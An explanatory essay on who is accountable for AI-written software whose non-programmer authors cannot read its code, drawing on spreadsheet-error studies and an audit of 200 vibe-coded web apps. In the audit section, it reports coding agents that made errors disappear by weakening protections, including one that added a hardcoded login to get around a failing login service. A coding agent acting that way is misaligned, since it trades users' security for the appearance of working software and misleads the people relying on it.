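# Accountability when software authors cannot read the code their AI wrote

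## Software made by people who cannot read its code

For most of the history of computing, a person who wanted a new program had to write it in a programming language or find someone who could. Now a person can describe the program in ordinary words, have a large language model write it, and use a commercial platform to put it online. Many people who make software this way have never learned to program. They can see what the program does on the screen but cannot read its source code, the text in a language such as Python or JavaScript that determines what the program will do in every case, including cases nobody has tried.

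If a program's maker cannot read its code, that is mostly the maker's own concern as long as nobody else uses it. Once colleagues or customers depend on the program, someone has to be accountable for it, and the obvious candidate is the maker, who does not know how it works.

### Programming outside the profession

People who are not programmers wrote programs long before AI did. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham et al., 2011), the standard survey of the subject, defines a program as a set of specifications that can take varying inputs and that a device can execute. This definition includes grading spreadsheets, e-mail rules and heating schedules.

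Ko and colleagues define *end-user programming* by the author's intent, regardless of skill. The author wants the program mainly for personal use, as a means to some other end. A veteran developer who writes a quick script to inspect some data is doing end-user programming. So is an accountant who makes a spreadsheet at home for a family loan, but not one who works on a tax spreadsheet that other accountants at the office share and maintain. People ordinarily use the label more loosely, calling someone an end-user programmer if they write programs, including spreadsheets, to support other work and not as a profession.

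The stricter definition matters because duties follow from it. Ko and colleagues argue that someone who intends a program for others has to plan for a wider range of uses, and that design and testing matter more. They decline to say where this begins, since nothing clearly separates a program for five people from a program for fifty. A program can also end up serving others without any plan, when untested code that someone wrote quickly for one afternoon's use turns out to be useful to the whole office.

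Companies use the term *citizen developer* for an employee outside the IT department who builds applications for colleagues, usually with tools the employer permits. The academic literature also uses a wider term, *end-user development*, which covers how nonprofessionals create, modify and extend software.

### From COBOL to vibe coding

The wish to program in plain language is almost as old as programming. Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025), in *Good Vibrations?*, trace it from COBOL, a business language with English-like syntax, to the "fourth-generation" languages, which came with the promise of "programming without programmers". But plain English alone was never enough, and the early systems that did understand it worked only in narrow domains. SHRDLU moved toy blocks, and LUNAR turned questions about Apollo geology into database queries.

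Large language models lifted that restriction, but with drawbacks. Pimenova and colleagues compare ways of programming in natural language by how much conversation they involve, how firmly something other than prose (worked examples, tests, a fixed data format) defines the meaning, and how the author verifies the result. Vibe coding involves a lot of conversation, very little beyond prose to define the meaning, and improvised checks.

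*Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) dates the term "vibe coding" to 2 February 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted a description of how he had begun to write software. He wrote that one should "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back to the AI without comment. If a bug survived, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. But Karpathy is an expert programmer, and he endorsed the method only as "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

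People soon began using the word outside both limits. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, complains that many people now apply it to any programming with AI, including the work of professionals who let a model write all their code and then review it carefully. The entry proposes calling that work "agentic programming". Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 publications in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, found the same disagreement, and gave two definitions. Under the minimum definition, a developer states the intent mainly in natural language and a language model writes and revises the code. Under the stricter one, the developer also does little or no line-by-line review and accepts the result mainly on how it behaves. The stricter definition is the useful one for questions of accountability, so vibe coding here means making software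 by describing it to an AI and accepting the code after reading little or none of it.

### Won't read and can't read

Even the strict definition groups together people in very different positions, because "little or no reading" covers both people who choose not to read the code and people who can't.

Some professional developers give a task to a *coding agent*, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human intervention, and then read and correct the result. These developers can explain why the code is as it is. Much self-described vibe coding is partly like this. Sarkar and Drosos analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which programmers vibe coded and thought aloud, and found that the programmers scanned the generated code, tried out the application and sometimes edited by hand.

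In his post, Karpathy is a professional who could read the code but doesn't. He wrote that it had grown beyond his usual comprehension and that he would "have to really read through it for a while". If something goes wrong, he can decide to spend those hours reading it.

A finance officer with no training in programming does not have that option without learning to program or finding someone who can. The officer and Karpathy both click "accept" when the software is made, but only Karpathy can read the code himself when it fails.

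The inability to read code comes in degrees. Someone fluent in spreadsheet formulas might follow the line that adds up a claim but not the lines that check a password. It is not wholly new either. Well before 2025, macro recorders, which turn a user's clicks into a program, were producing code that their users had not written. But the typical end-user programmer of the spreadsheet era wrote the formulas and could read them, even if the result often contained errors. With vibe coding, the author writes only the request, and the program is in a language the author does not know.

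There is little research on people who make software but cannot read its code. Siddeeq and colleagues drew definitions of vibe coding from 239 publications. Of these, 33 framed it as development by end users or non-programmers, and only eight of those were peer-reviewed. Sarkar and Drosos considered comparing programmers with non-programmers but dropped the idea because none of their videos showed anyone without programming expertise. Findings about "vibe coders" are therefore often about people who could have read the code, and may not apply to people who could not.

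The commercial appeal of AI coding tools lies largely with people who cannot code. Nick Baumann, a product manager at the coding-agent company Cline, says in Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* that the tools take these people "from zero to one", and engineers from one to ten. The gain for people who cannot code is enormous, but they have no earlier coding skill to fall back on.

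### How many people

No good count exists of authors who cannot read their own software. The available figures all count something nearby.

The classic estimate comes from Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers, who in 2005 projected the American workforce of 2012. According to Ko and colleagues, they expected fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work. That ratio of over eighteen to one only loosely supports the familiar claim that most programs come from outside the profession, because not all of the 55 million write formulas or queries, though many do.

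The figures on vibe coding come from the companies that sell it. Lovable, a Stockholm firm whose platform turns descriptions into web applications, was "closing in on 8 million users" in November 2025, according to its chief executive, quoted in *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round* (Çıtak, 2025). Users were then building 100,000 new products a day. On 19 November 2026, Lovable's head of growth reported 1.2 million new projects a week and more than 1 billion monthly visits to the finished applications (Verna, 2026, *How did Lovable grow so fast?*). If a "product" and a "project" are the same thing, the rate rose by about 70 percent in a year. *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (Lovable, 2026) puts the total at more than 60 million projects in August 2026. By September it was more than 70 million, according to a company figure repeated by the investment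 researchers at Sacra.

Replit, an older American platform, had 50 million users in March 2026, according to *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026), but these include students, teachers and engineers. *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) reports that the company hosts "hundreds of millions of projects". Replit has run other people's code for nearly a decade, so an unknown share of those projects was written by hand.

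Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) gives the closest available figure for how many of these makers cannot read code. It puts 80 percent of the people building on the platform in "self-identified non-technical roles", though some founders and designers program well. Not every project becomes a tool in use, either, and Lovable advertises to companies a feature that cleans up abandoned applications. Even after large deductions for both, the number of such tools would be substantial. If one project in a hundred became a working tool whose code its author could not read, Lovable alone would account for some 700,000 of them.

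Some citizen developers certainly work inside large organizations. By August 2026 Lovable had reached employees at nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, though perhaps only a few at each. Constantin (2026), in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*, adds that staff had often found the product themselves, which suggests that a fair number of citizen developers start before their employer gives permission.

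### An expense-claims tool

Suppose a finance officer is tired of collecting expense claims by e-mail. The officer opens one of these platforms and types a paragraph asking for an app where staff can log in, enter an expense, attach a photo of the receipt and give a bank account for repayment, and where finance can see all the claims and mark them as paid. A coding agent produces a first version. The officer tries it, asks for a monthly total and a larger button, tries the new version, and sends the link to 40 colleagues.

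This case is invented but realistic. Lovable lists internal tools, HR platforms and inventory systems among the things people build with it, and one customer it showcases built the finance tools of a 54-person company.

The officer sees a set of screens. Behind them, a program on a server handles each claim, a database holds names, amounts and account numbers, a separate store keeps receipt photos, and other code checks passwords. The officer mentioned none of these parts except the login, and the coding agent decided how each would work.

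The most delicate part is *access control*, the rules in a program that determine who may see or change which data. Each colleague should see only their own claims, and that is what appears when the officer logs in as a colleague to check. But the screen would look the same whether the server refuses requests for other people's claims, as it should, or the page merely leaves those claims out. In the second case, anyone could get them from the server by changing a number in the web address. Vibe-coded applications often have security faults, and the officer cannot detect a fault of this sort by looking at the screen.

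Professional developers look for such problems with tests and code reviews. A *test* runs the program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, one test might file claims for 30 and 12 euros and check that the total is 42. Another might log in as one employee, request a second employee's receipt, and check that the program refuses. Developers usually write tests as code so that they can repeat them after every change. A coding agent can write tests too, but the officer cannot read those either and has to take them on trust. In a *code review*, someone other than the author examines the code before anyone uses it. A reviewer of the expense tool would find the lines that fetch a claim and look for a check on who is asking.

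The next step is *deployment*, which puts a program where its users can reach it. In many companies this used to mean asking the IT department for a server, which gave a second person a chance to ask what the program was for. The new platforms make that request unnecessary. Replit writes the code and also supplies the cloud infrastructure to run it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026). Sacra reports that Lovable has bundled hosting, database, storage and login since September 2025. These platforms don't hide the code. Lovable can copy it to GitHub, a site where developers store and inspect code, and the officer could have a developer read it there, but nothing in the process requires that.

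There is also no requirement for an *approval*, meaning a recorded decision by a named person that colleagues may use a tool for a stated purpose. In this case, the officer's e-mail with the link took the place of an approval, and nobody recorded a decision.

The officer is an end-user programmer by occupation, but not by the test of intent that Ko and colleagues propose, because the officer intended the tool for other people from the first sentence of the request. Ko and colleagues classify programmers by experience and intent, and the officer belongs with those who have little experience and write for others. The survey's example of that combination is the computer science student, whose programs, unlike the officer's, are graded. *Vibe Coding* would limit the method to disposable software used only by its author or by a close group who understand and accept the risks, but nobody asked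 the officer's 40 colleagues whether they accepted any risks.

### What accountability asks for

*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Suppose one colleague opens the tool and finds another's bank details. The employer will want to know why the tool allowed it, since when, who else saw the data and whether it can happen again. A developer would check the code and the server's records. The officer can explain what they asked the AI to build, and can ask the AI to explain the program. The AI's explanation will be fluent and may well be right, but the officer cannot check it against the code.

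The officer needs no technical knowledge to bear the consequences of a fault, and the employer can reprimand the officer that same afternoon. Professional practice assumes that the person who takes the blame for a fault can also explain it. Here the officer can take the blame but cannot explain the fault, and could not have found it by reading the code beforehand.

People are often responsible for things they do not understand. An office manager who has the building rewired is responsible for the choice of electrician but never reads the wiring diagram, so reading the code cannot be a condition of all responsibility for it. But the manager's position is tolerable because the electrician can explain the work and has a livelihood to lose if it is bad. A coding agent can explain its work but has no livelihood to lose. Unless the employer brings in someone else, nobody at the company can both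 explain the code and lose a livelihood over it. This gets harder over time, because each change the officer requests can add code that no one there has read. That code adds to what engineers call comprehension debt, the gap between what people understand of a system and what they need to understand to maintain it.

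## Spreadsheet errors and why their makers miss them

Tools like the officer's expense app are too new to have much of a track record. But people who are not programmers have made spreadsheets for over forty years, and researchers have counted the errors in them since the 1980s. Most large spreadsheets seem to contain errors, even though their makers can read the formulas, and the makers tend to be confident that theirs have none.

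### Counting errors

Researchers usually measure spreadsheet errors by the *cell error rate*, the share of cells that contain an error. Some count all cells, and others count only those with formulas. Some count a copied error once, and others count every copy. Rates from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

In laboratory studies of spreadsheet errors, people build a small spreadsheet from a written problem, and the researchers can find every error because they know the right answer. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected these studies since the 1990s. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives an average cell error rate of 3.9 percent across 14 of them, in which 967 people worked alone. People make errors about as often in other mental work of similar difficulty. In four large collections of professional code inspections,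 for example, between 1.9 and 3.7 percent of lines contained errors.

In field audits, inspectors check spreadsheets that organizations already use, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Panko's summary covers 85 such spreadsheets. The inspectors, mostly from commercial auditing firms, spent several days on each and found errors in 94 percent.

Experience with spreadsheets prevents fewer errors than one might hope. In *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, Panko and Halverson (1996) asked business students to build a projected income statement, which took 42 cells in the model answer. Of the undergraduates who worked alone, 79 percent produced a spreadsheet with at least one error, compared with 56 percent of a group of MBA students who averaged 630 hours of spreadsheet experience.

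### Slips, wrong reasoning and things left out

*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) sorts the errors that produce a wrong number into three types. A *mechanical error* is a slip, such as mistyping a number or pointing a formula at the wrong cell. In a *logic error*, the maker uses the wrong method for a calculation or writes the right one incorrectly. In an *omission error*, the maker leaves out something the calculation needs.

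One of Panko's standard problems shows how an omission can go unnoticed. Part of the task is to price a lava rock wall 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick. Two workers will build it in three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, plus 20 percent for benefits. The rock costs $3 per cubic foot, and the bid adds 30 percent to the total cost as profit. Labor comes to $576 and rock to $720, so the right bid is $1,684.80. Someone who forgets that there are two workers gets $288 for labor and bids $1,310.40. That looks like a reasonable price for a wall, but it would leave the builder a profit of about $14 instead of $389.

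In one experiment with this problem, 53 percent of errors were omissions, and nearly all of those came from forgetting the number of workers, days or hours. Panko attributes the high share to the problem's wording, which packs all these numbers into two short sentences. With a different problem, omissions made up 31 percent of the errors, logic errors 45 percent and mechanical errors 23 percent.

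Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because they leave nothing on the sheet. Someone reading through the formulas can catch a wrong cell reference, but in the wall bid every formula is correct and the sheet is incomplete. To find the error, a checker has to go back to the problem and work out what the sheet should contain. If the maker misunderstood the problem, checking the sheet against the same misunderstanding will not help.

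A second person helps reduce spreadsheet errors. In Panko and Halverson's experiment, some students worked together at one screen in groups of two or four, and the groups were very good at eliminating omissions. They did less well with mechanical errors, because these happened quickly, often while the others were looking away.

### From one cell to the final result

An error rate of one or two percent sounds tolerable until one asks how many cells a result depends on. Suppose it depends on n cells, and each has a probability e of being wrong. Each cell is then right with probability 1 − e. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one cell makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the probability that all n cells are right is 1 − e multiplied by itself n times. The probability P that at least one of them is wrong is the remainder:

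P = 1 − (1 − e)^n

| Cell error rate (e) | Result depends on 25 cells | Result depends on 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 18% | 55% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

Real spreadsheets are often much larger than this. Panko cites a count in which 65,806 spreadsheets on the servers of two organizations averaged over 4,000 formulas each. Many of those formulas would have been copies, though, and copies break the independence assumption. If a maker gets the formula for January wrong and copies it across the year, all twelve months are wrong. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (Bradley and McDaid, 2009) therefore counts a block of copied formulas as one formula when estimating error rates. The n in the equation should be the number of different formulas that feed the result, which may be far smaller than the number of cells.

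Errors also cluster for other reasons. Someone who misunderstands depreciation will probably get it wrong in every formula that involves it, and some people are more careful than others. For a given average error rate, clustering usually means that fewer spreadsheets contain errors, but those that do contain more of them.

Panko and Halverson's figures provide a rough test of the equation. Their students who worked alone had a cell error rate of 5.6 percent. With 42 cells, the equation predicts errors in 91 percent of their spreadsheets, but the actual figure was 79 percent. For pairs, it predicts 80 percent, and the actual figure was 78 percent. For groups of four, it predicts 55 percent and the actual figure was 64 percent, but there were only 11 such groups, so the difference is one spreadsheet. The equation is fairly accurate for small spreadsheets, but not exact.

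It also gives only the probability that some cell is wrong. The final number is wrong only if the error reaches and changes it.

### How much the errors matter

In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (2008), Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson of Dartmouth College's business school agreed that errors were common but did not trust the published averages. They examined the field audits behind an earlier version of Panko's summary, which put the average cell error rate at 5.2 percent. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little detail about what counted as an error or how the auditors looked for errors.

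The biggest problem was a set of 30 financial models from one consulting firm. Its auditors had raised "issues" with 6.9 percent of the formulas, but an issue was only something to discuss with the developer. The auditors also reviewed first versions, which the developers then revised six times on average.

Without these 30 models, the share of spreadsheets with errors in Panko's 2016 summary falls from 94 percent to 91 percent (50 of 55). The cell error rate falls much more, from 5.2 percent to about 1.3 percent, and the lower figure is based on only 13 spreadsheets.

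That lower rate is close to what the Dartmouth team found in its own audit of 50 spreadsheets in use at various organizations. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007) reports errors in 0.8 to 1.8 percent of formula cells, depending on how an error is defined. According to Bradley and McDaid, the audit covered 270,722 formulas, and the higher figure includes poor practice that had not yet produced a wrong number, such as typing a tax rate directly into a formula. Formulas with wrong results made up 0.87 percent.

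In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) replied that the audit may have missed many errors. The auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, while commercial inspections take from 25 hours to several hundred. They also had no contact with the spreadsheets' makers, without which it is hard to know what a spreadsheet should have included.

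Aurigemma and Panko studied 44 student spreadsheets with known right answers and found that 84 percent of the 97 errors were "planning errors", in which the student had the wrong idea before typing anything. Such an error may leave no sign in the file. Professionals may make a different mix of errors from students, but Powell and colleagues at Dartmouth concede that they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they could not be sure it was wrong.

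Their next study largely avoided this weakness. Five organizations each found five volunteers, and each volunteer supplied one spreadsheet. Two researchers audited every spreadsheet separately and then went through each suspicious item with its developer. They raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors.

Correcting 47 of the 117 errors did not change any results, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell contained the same value as the right one. Of the 66 other errors whose effect could be expressed as a percentage, 47 changed the result by less than 10 percent, but four changed it by more than 100 percent. The largest error came to over $100 million. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors, six had only errors that changed no numbers, and ten had at least one error that changed a number.

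Five of the nine clean spreadsheets came from one small consulting company, whose spreadsheets the team called "works of art". *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) finds this anomalous and argues that nobody produces a large error-free spreadsheet by chance. Producing one would take repeated cell-by-cell testing by several people, or some other unusually good process.

The equation for P supports the argument about chance. If each of the five spreadsheets had 250 independent formulas, the study's minimum, and each formula had a 0.8 percent chance of error, the probability that all five would be clean is about 1 in 23,000. So either the company was far more careful than average or the auditors missed something, and the published figures do not show which.

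Much of the dispute comes from comparing studies that measure different things. Laboratory studies catch every error, but only in small spreadsheets that nobody will ever use. Audits find the errors that remain after a spreadsheet has been in use for some time, except those the auditors cannot see. The study of 25 spreadsheets is the only one here that systematically measured how errors affect results, and its volunteers had to choose a spreadsheet they understood well, which probably made the sample better than average.

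Judging by these studies together, most large spreadsheets probably contain an error somewhere. A substantial minority, 10 of the 25 in this one sample, contain an error that changes a number, and a few of those changes are enormous. These findings are more modest than the claim that "94 percent of spreadsheets are wrong".

### Why makers trust their spreadsheets

Few makers test their spreadsheets systematically. One explanation is that they see no need to. In a 1987 experiment, Brown and Gould asked nine highly experienced developers to build three spreadsheets each. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63 percent contained errors, and every developer made at least one error. Yet on average they described themselves as "quite confident" that their spreadsheets were accurate.

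A confidence rating of "quite confident," four on a five-point scale, is hard to compare with an error rate, so Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked students for a probability. Thirty-five students each built an income statement alone and estimated the chance that they had made an error. Their average estimate was 18 percent, but 86 percent had made one. When Panko showed a class the results and asked who thought they were among the few with no errors, well over half raised their hands. Students who worked in threes expected errors 13 percent of the time and made them 27 percent of the time. Their estimates were closer mostly because they made fewer errors, since they were about as confident as the students who worked alone.

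In a second experiment, Panko tried to lower students' confidence. Fifty-five students each built two spreadsheets, one of them the wall bid. Before they started, about half of them read that 80 percent of earlier students had got one task wrong and 40 percent had got the other wrong.

The warning made people more cautious at first. Students who had read it put their chance of an error at 56 percent on average, against 37 percent for the rest. By the time they finished, the estimates had fallen to 43 and 31 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Even so, 25 percent of the warned students got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7 percent of the others.

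That is a large relative improvement, but only seven of the 28 warned students made no errors, compared with two of the 27 who were not warned. The difference is statistically significant by the usual test only if one assumes beforehand that a warning could not make things worse. Three-quarters of the warned students still made at least one error.

Panko meant the warning as a substitute for real feedback, which shows people their own errors task after task. Research on experts in other fields suggests that real feedback matters. Bridge players, who analyze the outcome of every hand, judge their chances well. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but have no reason to study the results, and judge the game no better than anyone else. Spreadsheet makers are more like the dealers. A programming error often crashes the program, but a spreadsheet error usually just produces another number,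 and the maker may never discover it without an inspection.

Building a spreadsheet can also raise its maker's confidence. Across both groups in the second experiment, the students' average estimate of their chance of making an error fell from 49 percent before they began to 38 percent after they finished. Panko's explanation is that people catch and fix some errors as they go, and then feel that they are good at catching errors.

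People also badly underestimate how errors add up. Panko's students thought they had a 12.5 percent chance of getting any single cell wrong. At that rate, a 42-cell spreadsheet would have a 99.6 percent chance of containing an error, but nobody's estimate for a whole spreadsheet was close to that. Panko also describes an experiment by Reithel and colleagues in which people trusted long, well-formatted spreadsheets more than short ones, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error.

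Some errors survive for reasons other than overconfidence. When Powell and colleagues showed developers the errors in their spreadsheets, many developers were not especially surprised. Some had known that a formula "wasn't quite right" but had seen that it gave the right answer. Others said the result was close enough or that nobody used it any more. These developers had at least made a judgment about what was close enough, though they may have been wrong.

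### Failures that became public

Some errors do make the news. The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG), which studies such errors and how to prevent them, has collected these reports as "horror stories" for two decades. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) sorted 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 by cause. They had ChatGPT propose a first set of groups and then went through the cases by hand.

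| Cause | Incidents, 1995–2026 | Of these, 2020–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or logic | 35 | 8 |
| Wrong value typed in | 19 | 6 |
| Data damaged in copying, sorting or transfer | 17 | 6 |
| Hidden or embedded data disclosed | 12 | 8 |
| Poor control of the spreadsheet or overreliance on it | 10 | 3 |
| All other causes | 28 | 11 |

The top three rows list everyday mistakes, and together they account for 71 of the 121 incidents. In January 1995, an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left out a minus sign, which turned a loss of $1.3 billion into a gain, and the fund had to cancel a promised dividend. Almost thirty years later, Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that a single wrong date had cost it about $92 million.

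In 32 of the incidents, the type of cause did not require a calculation error. In the worst, in 2022, a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants in hidden rows that the sender could not see. The expense tool could expose colleagues' claims in much the same way.

Thorne and Collins do not tally how the failures came to light, but some of the individual stories include this detail. Often someone noticed that a result made no sense. Sutter County in California should have received about $25 million in state education money but got about $105 million, because a row had shifted in the file used to distribute the funds. The county noticed the excess and returned it.

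Sometimes an outsider found the error by redoing the work. Two Harvard economists had published an influential finding that growth falls sharply once public debt passes 90 percent of GDP. Other researchers obtained the economists' spreadsheet and found that one formula left out five countries. A mistake in a design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh went unnoticed for eight years, until inspectors judged the finished building unsafe to open. None of the makers in these cases found the error by rereading the spreadsheet.

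The collection shows that a very simple mistake can do great damage if an organization acts on the result without checking it. It cannot show how often spreadsheets fail, because nobody knows how many spreadsheets there were. It contains only failures that were serious enough to report and that someone traced to a spreadsheet, so it misses errors that people caught in time or never found. The apparent rise in recent incidents may partly reflect a harder search for them, since 28 cases in the catalog behind the analysis came from a deliberate search for reports published since mid-2024.

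### What carries over to AI-written code

The cell error rates measure how often people make mistakes when they write formulas themselves, so they do not apply to a language model, which makes different kinds of errors at a different rate. Thorne and Collins expect AI to make fewer typing slips but more repeated errors, since a model that gets a formula wrong may make the same mistake everywhere it uses that formula. The equation for P still applies to any result that depends on many parts, with the model's error rate in place of the person's. But repeated errors are not independent, so the equation's predictions would be less reliable.

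Omissions also occur when an AI writes the code, because they begin with the person who describes the problem. The finance officer never told the coding agent who should be able to see which claims. The agent may fill that gap sensibly, and perhaps better than the officer would have. But the officer would have to look in the code to find out how the agent filled it, whereas a spreadsheet maker who wonders whether the wall bid includes the second worker can look at the labor formula.

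The overconfidence results probably apply to vibe coding too, although none of the experiments involved AI. An author who vibe codes also watches errors disappear one after another, ends up with software that looks professional, and may never hear about the remaining errors. Warnings might make such authors more cautious, but the officer can't review the code the way a spreadsheet maker can review formulas, and can only try out the screens or ask for help.

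Many of the errors in the Dartmouth study were harmless, but it is much less clear that most errors in AI-written tools would be. Powell and colleagues suspect that developers fix the errors that affect important results and leave the trivial ones. The officer could likewise catch an error in the monthly total by adding up the claims by hand, but checking totals would not reveal a gap in access control.

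The Dartmouth auditors also depended on the developers to tell them which issues were errors. They raised 381 issues and, after talking to the people who had written the formulas, determined that 264 were not errors. If an auditor asked the finance officer about a suspicious line in the expense tool, the officer could say what the tool was supposed to do, but not whether that line did it.

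## Faults found in AI-written applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 web applications that were almost entirely AI-written. They found at least one *vulnerability*, a fault that an attacker can exploit, in 182 of them (91 percent).

### An audit of 200 applications

Vibe-coded applications aren't labeled as such, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for projects with traces left by two AI tools, Lovable and Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. They found 74,800 projects and kept 38,078 after removing those that were very small, very large, undocumented or only tutorials.

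They then looked at each project's history, which GitHub stores as a series of saved changes called *commits*. AI tools often sign the commits they make. They kept a project if AI had signed the first commit and at least 90 percent of all commits, and had written at least 90 percent of the lines of code. That left 9,041 projects, with a median length of 8,254 lines of code and a median time from first to last commit of a little over eight days.

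About 96 percent of these projects were web applications, and 984 of those were online at a working address. Deng and colleagues chose their 200 at random from those 984. AI auditors searched the code for possible vulnerabilities, and two of the researchers kept a finding only if both judged an attacker could exploit it.

The researchers found 1,186 vulnerabilities and rated 66 percent of them critical or high in severity. The median affected application had six. The 15 applications with 5,000 lines of code or fewer averaged about two vulnerabilities each, more per line than the larger applications.

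With 200 applications, the sampling error on the 91 percent is only about four percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that the sample may not represent private software, such as a company's internal expense tool, because all the applications had public code on GitHub.

The 90 percent rule measures only who wrote the code, so a professional who has Claude Code write everything and then reads each line would qualify. Many of the makers probably read little of their code, because eight days is not long for reading 8,000 lines. The study did not establish how skilled they were or whether they could read code.

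The study had no matched group of human-written applications. Deng and colleagues list figures from OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks common security faults in web applications. One type of fault affected 64 percent of their sample but under 4 percent of the applications in OWASP's data. They warn against comparing the two directly, because the data sets differ in scope and in how people looked for faults. The study therefore cannot show whether AI writes less secure applications than people do. This gap is less important for accountability, because even if human-written applications were just as insecure, their developers could at least read the code when someone reported a fault.

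### How one employee could read another's claim

The most common type of fault was *broken access control*, which means that the program lets people see or change data that they should not. It made up 339 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities. In the finance officer's expense tool, it could work like this:

1. Ana logs in. The server checks her password and gives her browser a token, a long random string that the browser sends with every later request.
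2. Ana clicks on her latest claim, and her browser asks the server for claim 1041.
3. The server looks up the token and establishes that the request comes from Ana. This step is *authentication*, and here it works.
4. The server should now check that claim 1041 belongs to Ana. The code leaves this out and fetches whichever claim has the number in the request.
5. Ana sees her claim, as she should. But if she changes 1041 to 1042 in the address bar, she sees Ben's claim, with his bank account number.

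The fault may be a single missing condition. The unsafe code looks up a claim by its number without also checking that it belongs to the right owner.

If the code that edits claims has the same fault, Ana could put her own account number on Ben's claim, and finance would pay her. The page may also hide the "mark as paid" button from everyone except finance staff, while the server accepts the command from anyone who sends it. Each kind of request needs a separate permission check, including requests for receipt photos and monthly exports.

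Of the 339 access control faults, 261 were in server code, which users never see. One audited application, which belonged to a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information through such a fault. The next most common types of fault were *injection*, in which the program runs an attacker's text as code, and authentication failures.

### How the faults got in

Two of the researchers investigated how each vulnerability arose by reading the faulty code, its comments and the commits that introduced it. They identified eight "failure modes" in three groups. Memory defects are security tasks that the agent started but did not finish. Objective defects arose when getting the application to work took priority over security. Knowledge defects arose when the agent or the user did not recognize a security requirement.

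| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a protection in one place but not everywhere it belongs | 110 |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | Temporary code stays in the finished application | 50 |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The design is good enough for a demonstration but not for real use | 174 |
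| Objective | Function-fix side effects | The agent fixes a visible error by weakening a protection | 100 |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that nobody asked for | 658 |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security | Safety depends on a step that the user does not know to take | 72 |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | The code relies on a technical feature that does not exist | 13 |
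| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The user asks for something unsafe and the agent builds it | 9 |

In one memory defect, the agent wrote a login page before the database had anywhere to store passwords. It left a note in the code to add the password check later, but never added it. Anyone who typed a registered user's e-mail address could log in as that user.

Another application also had an objective defect in its login. When the login service produced an error, the agent got around it by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. Similarly, if the officer complained that receipt photos wouldn't load in the expense tool, the agent could make the photo store public. The officer would see the photos appear and assume nothing was wrong.

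Knowledge defects accounted for 63 percent of the vulnerabilities, and nearly all of these defects involved hidden security rules. In a typical case, an application took text from an outside service and put it into a web page without first neutralizing any code in it, so an attacker's code could run in a visitor's browser. Users are unlikely to ask for this safeguard, and the page looks fine without it. An author who reread the request would notice the forgotten second worker in the wall bid, but not this omission.

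Users can also cause vulnerabilities. In one project, the user instructed the agent to put a secret key in the public code and protect it with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character by a fixed number of places, and the agent did so. The researchers attributed only nine vulnerabilities to user instructions, but they could identify these cases only when the instructions remained in the project, so the true number may be higher.

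### Better models, agents and prompts

Deng and colleagues also tested whether different tools or instructions would have prevented the faults. For 70 of the vulnerabilities, they restored the project to its state before the fault appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. They did this three times with each of eight set-ups, for a total of 1,680 runs. The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and a short request like one a non-expert might write. The other seven set-ups each changed one thing from the baseline.

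| Set-up | Runs in which the fault came back |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Agent with an added set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Request adds that the code must be well structured | 22.9% |
| Request adds that the agent should review its changes | 23.8% |
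| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

For someone who cannot read code, the most useful and easiest change is to ask for code that is "ready for production". This cut the rate by more than half, mostly by reducing hidden security rules and demo-oriented design. The added security instructions worked about as well, but someone has to install them.

The detailed technical request produced much less secure applications. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' logs that the agents had followed the instructions literally, which left less room for security measures the instructions did not mention. They advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. An officer who copies a technical specification from the internet as a precaution could end up with a less secure tool.

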